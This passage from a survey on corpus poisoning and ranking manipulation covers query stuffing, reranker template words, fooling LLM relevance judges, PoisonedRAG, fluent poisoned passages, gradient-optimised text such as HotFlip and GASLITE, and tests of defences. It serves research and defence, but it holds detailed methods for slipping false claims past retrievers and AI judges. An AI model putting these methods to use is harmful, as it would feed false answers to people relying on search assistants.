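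### The same attack on other collections

A single copy of the query can work better on other collections than it did on DL19 and DL20. Tamber and Lin repeated the test on five other collections with one copy of the query at the start of the passage. The table again gives the percentage of planted passages that ranked first.

| Collection | BGE-large, random passage | BGE-large, scrambled words | MonoT5-large, random passage | MonoT5-large, scrambled words |
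|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 14.0 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.2 | 34.4 | 14.8 | 26.0 |
| NFCorpus | 3.5 | 34.5 | 50.8 | 62.3 |
| FiQA | 2.8 | 48.1 | 74.6 | 88.6 |
| SciFact | 18.1 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 18.1 | 91.7 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

Rates were highest on SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER, which Tamber and Lin suggest may be because the queries there are claims to verify. Copying a claim such as "the Ostrel is the quietest kettle" into a document adds a sentence that looks like evidence for the claim, whereas copying the question "which electric kettle is quietest?" only adds a question. The claim may also be the payload, in which case the attacker needs no other text.

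Claims don't explain the high rates on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, or on NFCorpus. Competition from other relevant passages may matter there. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) concludes from its own attacks that a collection with many passages relevant to a query is harder to attack than one with few. This agrees with the condition for entering the top k, which doesn't depend on the collection's size. CLIMATE-FEVER, with 5.4 million passages, was the easiest to attack, while TREC-COVID, with 171,332, was among the hardest.

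Length may also contribute. Documents in SciFact and NFCorpus average more than 200 words, so a planted passage of ordinary MS MARCO length would benefit from the preference for short text. Tamber and Lin did not vary length and competition separately in these tests, so the relative importance of the two is unknown.

The embedding models in these experiments are several years old. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested a wider range, from small open models such as Contriever to commercial ones from Voyage and OpenAI, and found that stronger models were no more resistant. This gives no reason to expect that better models solve the problem. However, the paper's attack finds an effective opening fragment by scoring many candidates with the embedding model, so the result does not show how these models respond to plain copies of a query.

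### Adding the query to a page on the right subject

Adding the query to a passage is more likely to move it to first place if the passage is already relevant. Tamber and Lin added the query once to the start of passages that a model had ranked fifth for it. This moved 54.6% of the passages to first place with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large. The same change to random passages succeeded in 0.0% and 4.5% of cases, respectively.

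Most website owners could use this form of the technique. A manufacturer with a reasonable page about a quiet kettle could add the customer's question as a heading and possibly outrank several better pages. Many honest writers already use such headings to help readers find the answer.

The result also suggests that one copy of the query may be enough for an attacker whose payload is about the query's subject. The tests on random passages instead measure whether an attacker can promote anything at all, which is the worst case for an operator.

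### Stuffing a reranker's own prompt words

Website owners can also influence some rerankers without knowing the query. MonoT5 receives the query and the passage in a fixed template, with a label before each and a final label for relevance. It scores the passage by the probability it assigns to "true" as the next word. Since the passage sits inside the template, a website owner can put the template's own words into the passage.

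In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) measured how far altering a passage moved it in the ranking, using 1,000 BM25 candidates for each query in DL19 and DL20. Repeating the relevance label at the start of a passage raised it by an average of 63.6 places on DL19 with the base version of MonoT5, and 78% of passages moved up. On DL20 the average gain was 51.2 places.

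Much of the effect may come from the planted text looking like part of a template, rather than from the model treating it as a verdict on relevance. In the same experiment, adding the word for a negative verdict after the label raised passages by 47.4 places on DL19, compared with 31.1 for the positive word. A label unrelated to relevance raised them by 57.4 places, and by 111.7 with the smallest version of MonoT5.

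The largest version, with three billion parameters, hardly responded to the relevance label, but adding an ordinary word suggesting importance raised passages by 42.3 places on DL19. Larger versions therefore had different weaknesses, and a filter for the template's exact words would miss some attacks.

Some effects carried over to models without a prompt template. Adding certain synonyms of "relevant" raised passages by about 30 places with Electra, a reranker. ColBERT was mostly unaffected. With BM25, the added words lowered the passages' rankings because they appeared in none of the queries and only made the passages longer.

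Parry and colleagues found that passages near the top moved less than those further down, so an average gain of 60 places does not mean that a passage reaches the top k. They also estimated that if every non-relevant passage used whichever alteration helped it most, monoT5's nDCG@10 on DL19 would fall from 0.70 to 0.67. This is a noticeable loss for an operator, but far smaller than you would expect from the average gain in rank.

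Template words appeal to attackers because one alteration works for many queries, while copying a query helps mainly with that query and close variants. An attacker can add the same template words to every page of a site, but has to guess which reranker the system uses.

Newer rerankers prompt a general-purpose language model to compare several passages at once. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in one passage can make such a model abandon its ranking task and put that passage first.

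### LLM judges and pasted queries

Tamber and Lin tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, both from 2024, as LLM judges. The judges graded passages on a scale where 2 means that the passage has some answer to the query, and 3, the top grade, means that it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

GPT-4o almost never accepted a stuffed passage. It gave no grade of 2 or 3 to random or scrambled passages that started with the whole query, however many copies they contained. With keywords at the start, it gave a 2 or 3 in at most 1.0% of cases. Llama 3.1 was nearly as resistant on DL19 and DL20, except when keywords came at the end of scrambled text, where it gave a 2 or 3 in 22.3% of cases. On SciFact's claims, it gave a 2 or 3 in 40.2% of cases when scrambled words contained a single copy of the query.

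An earlier experiment found LLM judges much easier to fool. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with three prompts, first comparing their grades for ordinary passages with those of human assessors. The passages GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

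That difference could arise because passages containing the query's words are harder to judge, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They generated 100-word strings of random words, inserted the query once at a random position and asked for a relevance grade. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these strings as perfectly relevant. The other two prompts, one of which asked for an explanation, led to fewer errors.

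They also added the query to real passages that both the model and the human assessors had judged irrelevant. This produced more wrong grades than adding it to random words, but most of them were 1, which means a passage is related to the query but doesn't answer it.

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. Alaofi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found it highly resistant, especially with random words. Their most striking figure comes from an older version of GPT-4, which Tamber and Lin did not test. The prompt can't explain the gap, because Tamber and Lin took theirs from the simplest prompt Alaofi and colleagues used.

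The studies also differ in their choice of passages and definition of an error. Alaofi and colleagues used irrelevant passages that search systems had retrieved for the query, so the passages were often close to its subject. They measured the average distance from the correct grade of 0, which counts a grade of 1 as an error, while Tamber and Lin counted only grades of 2 and 3 as errors. No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

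GPT-4o's resistance is also limited to text that has little to do with the query. When Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, the model raised 46.0% of them to 3 and lowered about 6%. As with the embedding models and rerankers, a pasted query therefore helps most when the passage is already close to an answer.

These errors matter even without an attack, because researchers use LLM grades to evaluate search systems and sometimes to train rankers. A judge that overrates query words would favour retrievers with the same fault and could pass it on to rankers trained on its grades. Checking the judge's overall agreement with people may not reveal the problem. Alaofi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the simplest prompt agreed with human assessors about as well as people agree with one another, yet the same model and prompt accepted a quarter of the nonsense strings.

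They also tried adding a sentence that falsely described the passage as a perfect answer. It had no effect on most of the larger models and did less damage overall than a pasted query. A judge may detect an explicit attempt to influence its grade and still treat matching words as evidence of relevance.

### An unrelated sentence in a good passage

To test sentence injection, Tamber and Lin took each model's highest-scoring passage for a query, inserted a random sentence at the start and added the modified passage to those being ranked. BGE-base ranked it in the top five in 34.2% of cases, fine-tuned E5 in 66.4% and MonoT5-base in 57.3%. Adding a second unrelated sentence lowered these rates, as would be expected if unrelated text dilutes a passage's relevance.

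The attack worked better with the sentence at the end of the passage, where MonoT5-base ranked the altered passage in the top five in 96.9% of cases and first in 16.7%. Pasted queries worked better at the start, and the same bias explains both results. Models that give extra weight to the start of a passage raise its score for a query placed there and barely lower it for an unrelated sentence at the end.

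It is hard for an altered copy of a passage to rank first because it has to beat the original. Tamber and Lin avoided this by having GPT-4o write a new passage for each query and inserting the random sentence at its start. With passages of about 100 words, first-place rates rose from 2.5% to 24.1% for BGE-base and from 0.4% to 35.5% for MonoT5-base. Top-five rates rose less, from 34.2% to 55.7% for BGE-base and from 57.3% to 74.4% for MonoT5-base, as one would expect if part of the gain came from no longer competing with the original.

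An attacker who has a language model write the passage, instead of copying the best existing one, also doesn't need to know which passage is best. Anyone with a language model can ask it for a good answer to a likely question and then add a sentence to that answer.

GPT-4o, which had resisted pasted queries, gave 97.9% of the relevant passages a grade of 2 or 3 when an unrelated sentence was added at the start, and gave 53.2% the top grade. With two unrelated sentences, these figures rose slightly to 99.0% and 55.7%. Llama 3.1 gave a 2 or 3 to 59.5% of passages with one unrelated sentence.

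The 97.9% is less alarming than it looks because the passage still answers the query, and the grading scale allows a 2 when an answer is surrounded by extraneous information. Only the top grade clearly breaks the instructions, since a passage containing a random sentence is not dedicated to the query. The judge may be grading most of these passages fairly well, but its task doesn't include checking what else they contain, so an operator who uses relevance grades as a safety check would still let the payload through.

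Hateful sentences made little difference to most embedding models and rerankers. In a comparison that matched sentence lengths, BGE-large put passages with potentially hateful sentences in the top five in 79.4% of cases, compared with 70.1% for passages with random sentences. GPT-4o gave the top grade less often to passages with hateful sentences, 41.4% against 63.1%, but still gave 96.0% of them at least a 2.

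Tamber and Lin then added two rules to GPT-4o's prompt. One required a grade of 0 for passages with harmful content unrelated to the query, and the other ruled out a 3 for passages with any unrelated content. Averaged over several positions and numbers of insertions on DL19, the share of passages with random sentences that received a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. The share that received at least a 2, which the new rules still permitted, fell only from 96.6% to 89.5%. For passages with potentially hateful sentences, where the rules required a 0, the share that received at least a 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%.

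The stricter prompt also made ordinary grading worse. The average difference between GPT-4o's grades and those of human assessors rose from 0.563 to 0.637 on DL19 and from 0.461 to 0.564 on DL20.

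## How is ordinary prose written to match many phrasings of a question?

Semantic stuffing aims to match many wordings of a question, while pasting a query into a text matches just one. The passage usually has one part that brings its vector close to the question's and another that carries the payload.

### A question followed by a false answer

PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, is the simplest version. Its planted texts must be retrieved and then cause the model to give a wrong answer the attacker chose. These requirements can conflict because adding evidence for the answer can make a text less similar to the question.

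Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict by writing the two parts separately. They first have a language model write a short text supporting the wrong answer, then ask the model the question with only that text as context. If it doesn't give the wrong answer, they generate another text. This took one to three attempts on average. They reason that a text that produces the wrong answer alone is more likely to do so among other passages.

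They add the retrieval part only after that, and it must bring the whole text close to the question without weakening the evidence. An attacker with no access to the retriever puts the question itself at the start of the text, because nothing is more similar to the question and a question makes no claim that could contradict the payload.

With five planted texts per question and five passages read, the answer attack rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million texts) and 91% on MS MARCO (8.8 million). Across eight language models, it ranged from 88% to 99%.

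Planting as many texts as the model receives raises these rates, because often no genuine passage is left to contradict the payload. When the retriever returned 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. The scoring is also lenient, because a reply counts as a success if the chosen answer appears anywhere in it. When people checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, they counted 92% as successes, compared with 97% under this scoring.

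The false text can sometimes be retrieved without the copied question, because a text that answers a question often names the same people and places. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the false text alone filled 99% of the top-k slots and changed every answer. On MS MARCO it filled only 36%.

Zou and colleagues gained little from access to the retriever. When they optimised the first part of each planted text against the embedding model, the texts filled slightly more of the top-k places on two of the collections, but the attack on the answers succeeded no more often.

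They also had GPT-4 paraphrase each question five times, while keeping the planted texts the same. The answer attack rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Embedding models place paraphrases near each other, so a text built around one wording is usually close to the others. But the share of top-k places filled by planted texts on MS MARCO fell from 89% to 70%, so an attacker could still gain by covering more wordings.

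### Covering the parts of a question

A question pasted above a paragraph can look odd to users, since many assistants show the passages they cite. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, point out that these citations also help attackers, who can see which sites an assistant draws on and what wording its retriever favours. In a trial, they published a profile of an invented person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity used it in their answers. This was an easy case because the profile had no honest passages about that person to compete with.

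Their method replaces the copied question with text that covers its parts. A language model splits the question into meaningful phrases and labels each one's role. For "which electric kettle is quietest?", the roles might be product, property and comparison. The model then examines how the retrieved documents express each part and writes a new document that expresses them all. It also includes the question's own words where they fit, so that lexical retrievers find the document too.

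Different phrasings of a question share most of these parts, so a passage that covers them should match many phrasings, as should any thorough answer.

The payload is more aggressive than PoisonedRAG's. It presents the wrong answer as fact and the correct one as outdated, in case unpoisoned passages also reach the model.

The table compares this method with copying the question and adding a false text after it, using the dense retriever Contriever and GPT-4o. Accuracy is the percentage of replies that contain the correct answer. The last two columns give the average number of planted passages among the five returned.

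| Collection | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, copied question | Accuracy, fluent text | Planted, copied question | Planted, fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.5 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| HotpotQA | 46.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 | 5.00 | 4.93 |
| MedQA | 83.7 | 82.9 | 42.5 | 5.00 | 3.90 |

The fluent text reached the top five less often but did more damage. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the copied question filled every place in the top five, yet accuracy barely changed. Better retrieval therefore can't explain the fluent text's advantage. The attack on the correct answer may explain it, but the two methods differ in both parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

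Choi and colleagues count an attack as successful if a planted passage is retrieved and the reply lacks the correct answer, whatever the model says instead. By this definition, 81.8% of attacks succeed on Natural Questions with Contriever as the retriever. About half of the replies already lacked the correct answer before the attack, so the 33-percentage-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage.

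The fluent text also scored higher for naturalness than the copied question, with 4.78 versus 4.30 on Natural Questions and 4.91 versus 2.83 on MedQA.

### Adding relevance to a finished text

Sometimes the attacker already has a document to promote and doesn't want to change its message. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) add one sentence to such a document and leave the rest unchanged. A language model reads the top-ranked passages for the query and writes a sentence that shares several key terms with them. The sentence must not contain the query or answer it, because either would make the manipulation easier to notice. For example, the model might add a remark to a page selling earplugs about people in thin-walled flats comparing the noise of their kettles.

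A reranker then ranks the altered document, and the language model revises its unsuccessful sentences, using the best ones so far as a guide. The successful sentences become training data for a second model, which learns to write such sentences directly. Bigdeli and colleagues say this second model needs no further access to the reranker, but their procedure still uses the reranker to choose among the second model's suggestions.

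In the training data, the best sentence moved 62.2% of documents ranked between 51 and 100 into the top ten. For documents ranked 996 to 1,000, the figure was 29.1%. These rates are close to a best case because they count only the most successful sentence and position for each document. The reranker also reordered only 1,000 passages that BM25 had found, so even the lowest-ranked documents had already passed a lexical search for the query.

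*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds existing documents instead of new sentences. It sends the query to the system, then uses the returned documents as queries to collect more text on related topics. It groups these documents by vector similarity and creates one candidate per group by appending a representative document from that group to the payload. Finally, it swaps words for synonyms that raise the score in an imitation of the retriever.

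They tested this on 300 queries from MS MARCO's collection of full documents. The table shows the percentage of payloads that reached the dense retriever's top ten, by their original rank.

| Change to the payload | Ranked 101–200 | Ranked below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Query words inserted at random | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| Related document appended | 27.4 | 4.5 |
| Synonyms swapped | 47.2 | 15.6 |
| Document appended and synonyms swapped | 55.4 | 34.9 |

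An appended document alone did worse than crude term spamming. But for payloads that started far from the query, combining it with synonym swaps achieved a higher rate than the two methods' separate rates added together. Wei and colleagues explain that the appended text gives the swaps a better starting point.

Most of the gain disappeared when a reranker reordered the retriever's top 100. Among altered documents that had started at ranks 101–200, 13.5% finished in the top ten and the average rank was 63.5. Randomly shuffling the 100 documents would have put 10% in the top ten, with an average rank of 50.5. Of the altered documents that had started below rank 1,000, only 4.9% finished in the top ten. The reranker pushed most of the altered documents down, though Wei and colleagues describe them as still effective against it.

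### Fitting the payload into its surroundings

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) hides a false claim in a passage that already ranks first for the question. The method first uses access to the embedding model to replace some of the passage's words while keeping its score high and its text fluent. A language model then appends a sentence that states the claim in the same style and vocabulary.

With one planted passage per question, the retrieval rate at 10 was 84.6% and the answer attack rate was 57.5% on a 361,000-passage subset of Natural Questions. On the full MS MARCO collection, the rates were 81.3% and 54.8%. These attack rates are lower than PoisonedRAG's published results partly because Qian planted one passage instead of five and had GPT-4 judge whether the reply endorsed the claim. Under the same conditions, Qian's version of PoisonedRAG had an attack rate of 48.2% on Natural Questions.

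The word replacements matter more for retrieval than how well the payload sentence fits the passage. Without the replacements, the retrieval rate fell to 38.2%, even though the payload sentence suited a passage that had ranked first. Adding a sentence on the right subject can still change the whole passage's vector. Replacing the fitted payload sentence with a fixed template lowered the answer attack rate only from 57.5% to 54.2%.

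Some of Qian's answer attack rates look too high. An earlier method that plants meaningless strings scored 38.4% in Qian's tests but 1% in tests by Zou and colleagues. A passage with the word replacements but no false claim scored 21.3%, more than the 14.7% for a passage with the claim but no word replacements. Something other than the planted claim seems to have contributed to these rates, so the 57.5% may also overstate the claim's effect.

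Qian's tests also show that fluent text written for one question doesn't necessarily cover others. About a third of successful attacks failed when the question was rephrased. In 43.5% of the 200 failures Qian examined, the new wording had changed what the system retrieved. Optimising one passage for two related questions gave a retrieval rate of 76.3%, compared with 58.4% for five questions. An attacker who wants to cover many questions may therefore need several passages.

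The attack was less effective in two further tests, but it still worked. The average retrieval rate was 64.7% against five retrievers that the attacker had not optimised for, and 74.2% in a collection of 21 million passages. Adding Wikipedia passages puts more text on the question's subject into the collection, so the planted passage needs a higher score to be retrieved.

### Defences against a fitted passage

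Qian tested several defences on Natural Questions. Some change which passages reach the language model. Another has the model answer from each passage separately and then takes a vote, so one persuasive passage can't affect how the model reads the others.

| Defence | Retrieval rate at 10 (%) | Answer attack rate (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 57.5 | |
| Lexical and dense search combined | 79.2 | 52.3 | not reported |
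| Reranker | 73.2 | 46.8 | 120 ms more |
| Combined search and reranker | 67.3 | 41.5 | 120 ms more |
| Vote over 5 passages | 84.6 | 38.2 | 5 times the delay |
| Vote over 10 passages | 84.6 | 31.4 | 10 times the delay |
| All of these, 5 passages | 67.3 | 25.6 | 6 times the delay |
| All of these, 10 passages | 67.3 | 21.3 | 11 times the delay |

Voting reduced the answer attack rate most, but it did not stop the attack, even though the planted passage had only one vote. That passage could presumably win when the other passages gave different answers or none. Voting could also reject a correct answer that appears in only one passage, and Qian does not report how the defences affected answers to ordinary questions.

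An attacker who knows about the reranker can recover some of the loss. When Qian also used the reranker's score to choose words, the retrieval rate against it rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, and the answer attack rate rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. Preparing each passage took 42 minutes instead of 15. Qian tried this only with the smallest reranker and did not adapt the attack to voting.

Filters missed most of the planted passages. One used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, which is high for garbled writing. It caught 8.7% of the planted passages at a threshold that would also flag nearly 5% of legitimate ones. A filter based on GPT-4 caught 14.2%, and two detectors that look for unusual passages caught 31.6% and 34.2%.

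The two papers disagree about whether perplexity can detect PoisonedRAG texts. Qian's filter caught 78.6% of them, while Zou and colleagues found that catching most of them meant flagging many legitimate texts too. Qian's PoisonedRAG texts took 12 minutes each to produce, which suggests that their wording was optimised instead of made by pasting in the question. But Zou and colleagues found their own optimised texts only slightly easier to detect, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

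People did not reliably spot the fitted passages either. Ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of them, compared with 7.3% of honest passages and 56.7% of PoisonedRAG texts. With 150 passages of each kind, the difference between fitted and honest passages was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but the sample is too small to conclude that readers can't tell them apart.

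### Does naming the expected answer raise the score?

A passage might also score well because it names the answer that the embedding model already associates with the question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested this with pairs of one-sentence passages. For the question "Where was Mozart born?", one pair would be "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Prague". Both sentences address the question equally directly, so a retriever that matched only the subject and the relation would score them equally.

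Dense retrievers are built on language models, which already associate Mozart with Salzburg. Avigad and colleagues measured the strength of such associations by

x = log p(expected answer) − log p(alternative answer),

where each p is the probability that the model gives an answer before seeing either passage. They then checked whether a larger x went with a larger gap in retrieval score.

All eight retrievers tested showed the bias, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. Each also scored the expected answer higher in more than half of its 1,000 pairs. The highest correlation came from a version of Qwen3-Embedding, the newest family in the test, so the bias isn't limited to older models.

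A harder test compared sentences that named the expected answer but gave the wrong relation, such as "Mozart worked in Salzburg", with sentences that gave the right relation but the wrong answer, such as "Mozart was born in Prague". The correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.30, but still positive for every retriever. Naming the expected answer can therefore raise a passage's score even when the passage doesn't answer the question.

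The size of the advantage in a real search is unknown. The passages were template sentences, the answers were single tokens, and the sample included only pairs where the model already favoured the expected answer. The highest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the score gap.

This bias should usually work against an attacker, whose wrong answer is rarely the expected one. It would also work against an honest newcomer, since a page that correctly names the little-known Ostrel as the quietest kettle may score lower than the same page naming a famous brand. Attackers might avoid the disadvantage by mentioning the expected answer and rejecting it, as the texts of Choi and colleagues do, but neither paper measures whether this raises the score.

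### Where useful writing ends and stuffing begins

Honest FAQs also cover many phrasings of a question, often with help from a language model, because their writers want people to find them. Search works better when pages use their readers' words. Matching many phrasings therefore doesn't by itself make a text stuffed.

Two hard cases help to test other criteria. In the first, the Ostrel kettle is quiet, and its maker publishes a page of forty questions, from "Is the Ostrel noisy?" to "Will the Ostrel wake my baby?", all with nearly the same true answer. In the second, a well-written guide accurately explains why kettles are loud and how to compare them, but makes one false claim, that the Ostrel is the quietest on sale.

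Intent is a poor test because both authors, like most publishers, want a high rank. An operator also can't infer intent from the text, since a support team could have copied the same forty questions from customers' emails.

Another criterion could be whether the payload is unrelated to the query. This would exclude the random sentences that Tamber and Lin inserted into relevant passages, and the earplug advertisement disguised as a page about kettles. It would accept both hard cases, since each payload is about quiet kettles. It would also accept PoisonedRAG, whose payload always answers the question, even though a false answer can be more harmful than an unrelated advertisement that a reader can recognise as out of place.

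Usefulness is a better criterion. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spam by whether a change improves a page's true value, which suggests a practical test of removing the text that raises the rank and asking what a reader loses. Readers would usually lose very little without the sentences in *Led to Mislead*, because the rules don't allow those sentences to answer the query. The documents that Wei and colleagues append are harder to judge, because they may contain useful information that the collection already has elsewhere.

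The forty-question page looks stuffed if the operator judges it as a whole, because a reader would lose almost nothing if thirty-nine of the entries disappeared. But the operator could instead judge the chunk that a user sees. Someone who asks an assistant about a sleeping baby may see only the entry about babies, which is a good answer. A reasonable compromise is to keep entries that add something specific, such as a noise level measured through a bedroom wall, and treat the rest as duplicates.

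The guide passes the usefulness test because the text that gets it retrieved is accurate and helpful. The false sentence is a fault, but it contributes little to the guide's rank. An operator could perfectly enforce a rule against stuffing and still return the guide, so catching the false claim requires checking it against other sources.

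## How is text optimised directly against an embedding model?

An attacker who can run the embedding model can compute the vectors of many phrasings of a question, whereas someone who writes prose to match those phrasings has to guess where their vectors lie. The attacker collects likely questions, works out which vector would be most similar to theirs on average, and searches for text whose vector is close to it. The resulting text often makes no sense, but the attacker can attach it to a payload that does.

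### The best place for a single passage

Suppose n questions have vectors q₁ to qₙ and the passage has vector p, all of length 1. Cosine similarity is then simply the dot product, and the passage's average similarity to the questions is

(q₁ · p + … + qₙ · p) / n = m · p,

where m is the mean of the question vectors. This is highest when p points the same way as m, so the ideal vector is m / ‖m‖, the normalised mean. The average similarity at that point is ‖m‖, which is close to 1 if the questions point in similar directions and much lower if they are spread out.

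If the vectors for "which electric kettle is quietest?" and "kettle that won't wake a baby" are 60° apart, a planted passage whose vector is at their normalised mean is 30° from each and scores cos 30°, or 0.866, for both. If it has to beat an honest passage that scores 0.80 for each question, it enters the top k for both. If the questions are 90° apart, the planted passage is 45° from each, scores only 0.707, and misses the top k for both. The break-even angle between the questions is about 74°.

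Targeting more questions with one passage also lowers its score for each. If every pair of questions is 60° apart, each question's similarity to the normalised mean is √((n + 1) / 2n) for n questions. That gives 0.866 for two questions, 0.816 for three and 0.791 for four, so one passage can beat the 0.80 threshold for three such questions but not four. Two passages, each aimed at two of the four questions, would score 0.866 for each question.

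Attackers therefore group the questions and plant one passage per group. They usually form the groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters, each centred on its average. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best grouping is computationally intractable in general, but k-means performed best for a given number of passages in most of their tests.

A high average similarity doesn't guarantee a place in the top k. Suppose two questions have the same vector and a third is at 90° to them. A passage at the normalised mean of the three vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.894 to the first two questions and 0.447 to the third. If the threshold for reaching the top k is 0.95, that passage isn't retrieved for any of them, while a passage matching only the first two could be retrieved for both. Average similarity is still a reasonable target for an attacker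 who doesn't know the threshold.

For retrievers that rank by the dot product, however, a longer vector scores higher. In the 90° case, doubling the length of the planted vector raises its score from 0.707 to 1.414 for both questions. If the attacker can find text that produces a long enough vector, a single passage could in principle outrank every legitimate one for a wide range of questions.

### Searching for the text

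Computing the ideal vector is easy, but no formula turns a vector back into text. Trying every text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ texts of 30 tokens (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*).

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers, narrows the search. An embedding model represents each token by an input vector before processing the text. With access to the model's weights, the attacker can compute the gradient g, which shows how the similarity would change if a token's input vector moved slightly in any direction. Replacing a token whose input vector is e with one whose input vector is e′ should change the similarity by roughly

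(e′ − e) · g.

One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary. The attacker then runs the model on the few most promising replacements, keeps the best one if it raises the similarity, and repeats at another position.

The estimates are rough because the gradient describes only small movements, and swapping a token is a large jump. Su and colleagues found that the replacement with the best estimate was actually the best only 9% of the time, but the best replacement was among the top ten estimates 58% of the time. The attacker therefore checks several candidates with the model.

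Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, applied this search to retrieval. They used one set of Natural Questions queries to make 50-token passages, planted them among 2.6 million others, and searched with a separate set of queries the attacker had not seen. The table shows the retrieval rate at 20, in percent.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
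|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

Natural Questions covers all kinds of subjects, so a single passage should fail, and it did against all four retrievers except Contriever. All four rank by dot product, but only Contriever had not been trained on questions paired with relevant passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are easier to attack on questions unlike those in their training. With more passages, each one targets a smaller, more uniform group of questions, and with 500 the attack reached at least half of the questions on every single-vector retriever tested.

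These passages carried no message. When Zhong and colleagues put a fixed conspiracy theory at the start of each one, the rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

Su and colleagues improved the search by considering replacements at every position in each step. HotFlip considers one random position per step, so it can get stuck choosing positions where it has already tried the best candidates. With their method, a single planted passage was retrieved for 80.92% of unseen Natural Questions queries on ANCE, about 15 percentage points more than with HotFlip. However, they searched only 10,000 randomly chosen passages. A random sample of that size omits most of the genuine passages relevant to any question, so the planted passage had less competition. This probably explains most of the gap between their rates and the 1.0% in the table.

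### What GASLITE changed

GASLITE, the attack Ben-Tov and Sharif presented in full at a security conference in 2025, has the same objective but searches more effectively. It saves time by replacing several tokens for each gradient calculation, and makes its gradient estimates more reliable by averaging them over several slightly altered versions of the text.

The third change ensures that the retriever processes the same tokens the attacker optimised. The attacker publishes ordinary text, which the retriever may split into different tokens, and the passage can then have a quite different vector from the one the attacker optimised. GASLITE therefore discards any replacement if converting the tokens to text and back would change them. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

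Each GASLITE passage starts with a payload, which the search leaves untouched, followed by the optimised text. The optimised text can bring the passage closer to the question than a copy of the question would, because it can also counteract the payload's effect on the vector. Suppose, as a simplification, that the two parts' vectors add up, the question points along (1, 0) and the payload contributes (0, 1). Copying the question adds (1, 0), for a total of (1, 1) and a similarity of 0.707. Adding a vector of the same length that points partly away from the payload, (0.8, −0.6), gives (0.8, 0.4) and a similarity of 0.894.

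The similarity scores show the same advantage. With MiniLM, the payload alone had an average similarity of 0.016 to the question. Adding copies of the question raised this to 0.618, and adding optimised text raised it to 0.974.

### Known questions and unseen ones

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine embedding models at three levels of attacker knowledge, using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. For the second level, they chose eight topics, such as Harry Potter, and gave the attacker half of the questions about each.

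| Attacker knows | Passages planted | Result on the questions tested |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | First place every time, on all nine models |
| The topic | 10 | Top ten for more than half of unseen questions, on six of nine models |
| Only a sample of general questions | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen questions, on most models |

A known question is the easiest target because the ideal vector is the question's own, not an average over several questions. Passages stuffed with copies of the question reached the top ten in 31% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Stuffing passages with sample questions on a topic rarely worked for unseen questions on that topic, except with Contriever. Optimisation therefore helps an attacker who knows only the topic much more than one who knows the question.

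To find out what still limited the attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif put the ideal vectors into the index without any text. In the topic test, GASLITE's passages achieved most of the ideal vectors' success on every model, so a better search could add only a little. The main obstacle is how widely the questions are spread, which planting more passages addresses directly.

They also tried to promote an invented phone brand, using a language model to write 150 shoppers' questions and 200 passages for competing brands. Ten plain advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top ten. After they optimised these advertisements against half of the questions, the advertisements reached the top ten for 76.2% of the other half. The collection had about 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone, which reached the top ten for 77.5% of the questions before the attack and 75.0% afterwards. Because one language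 model wrote all the questions, the unseen ones may resemble the attacker's sample more closely than real shoppers' questions would.

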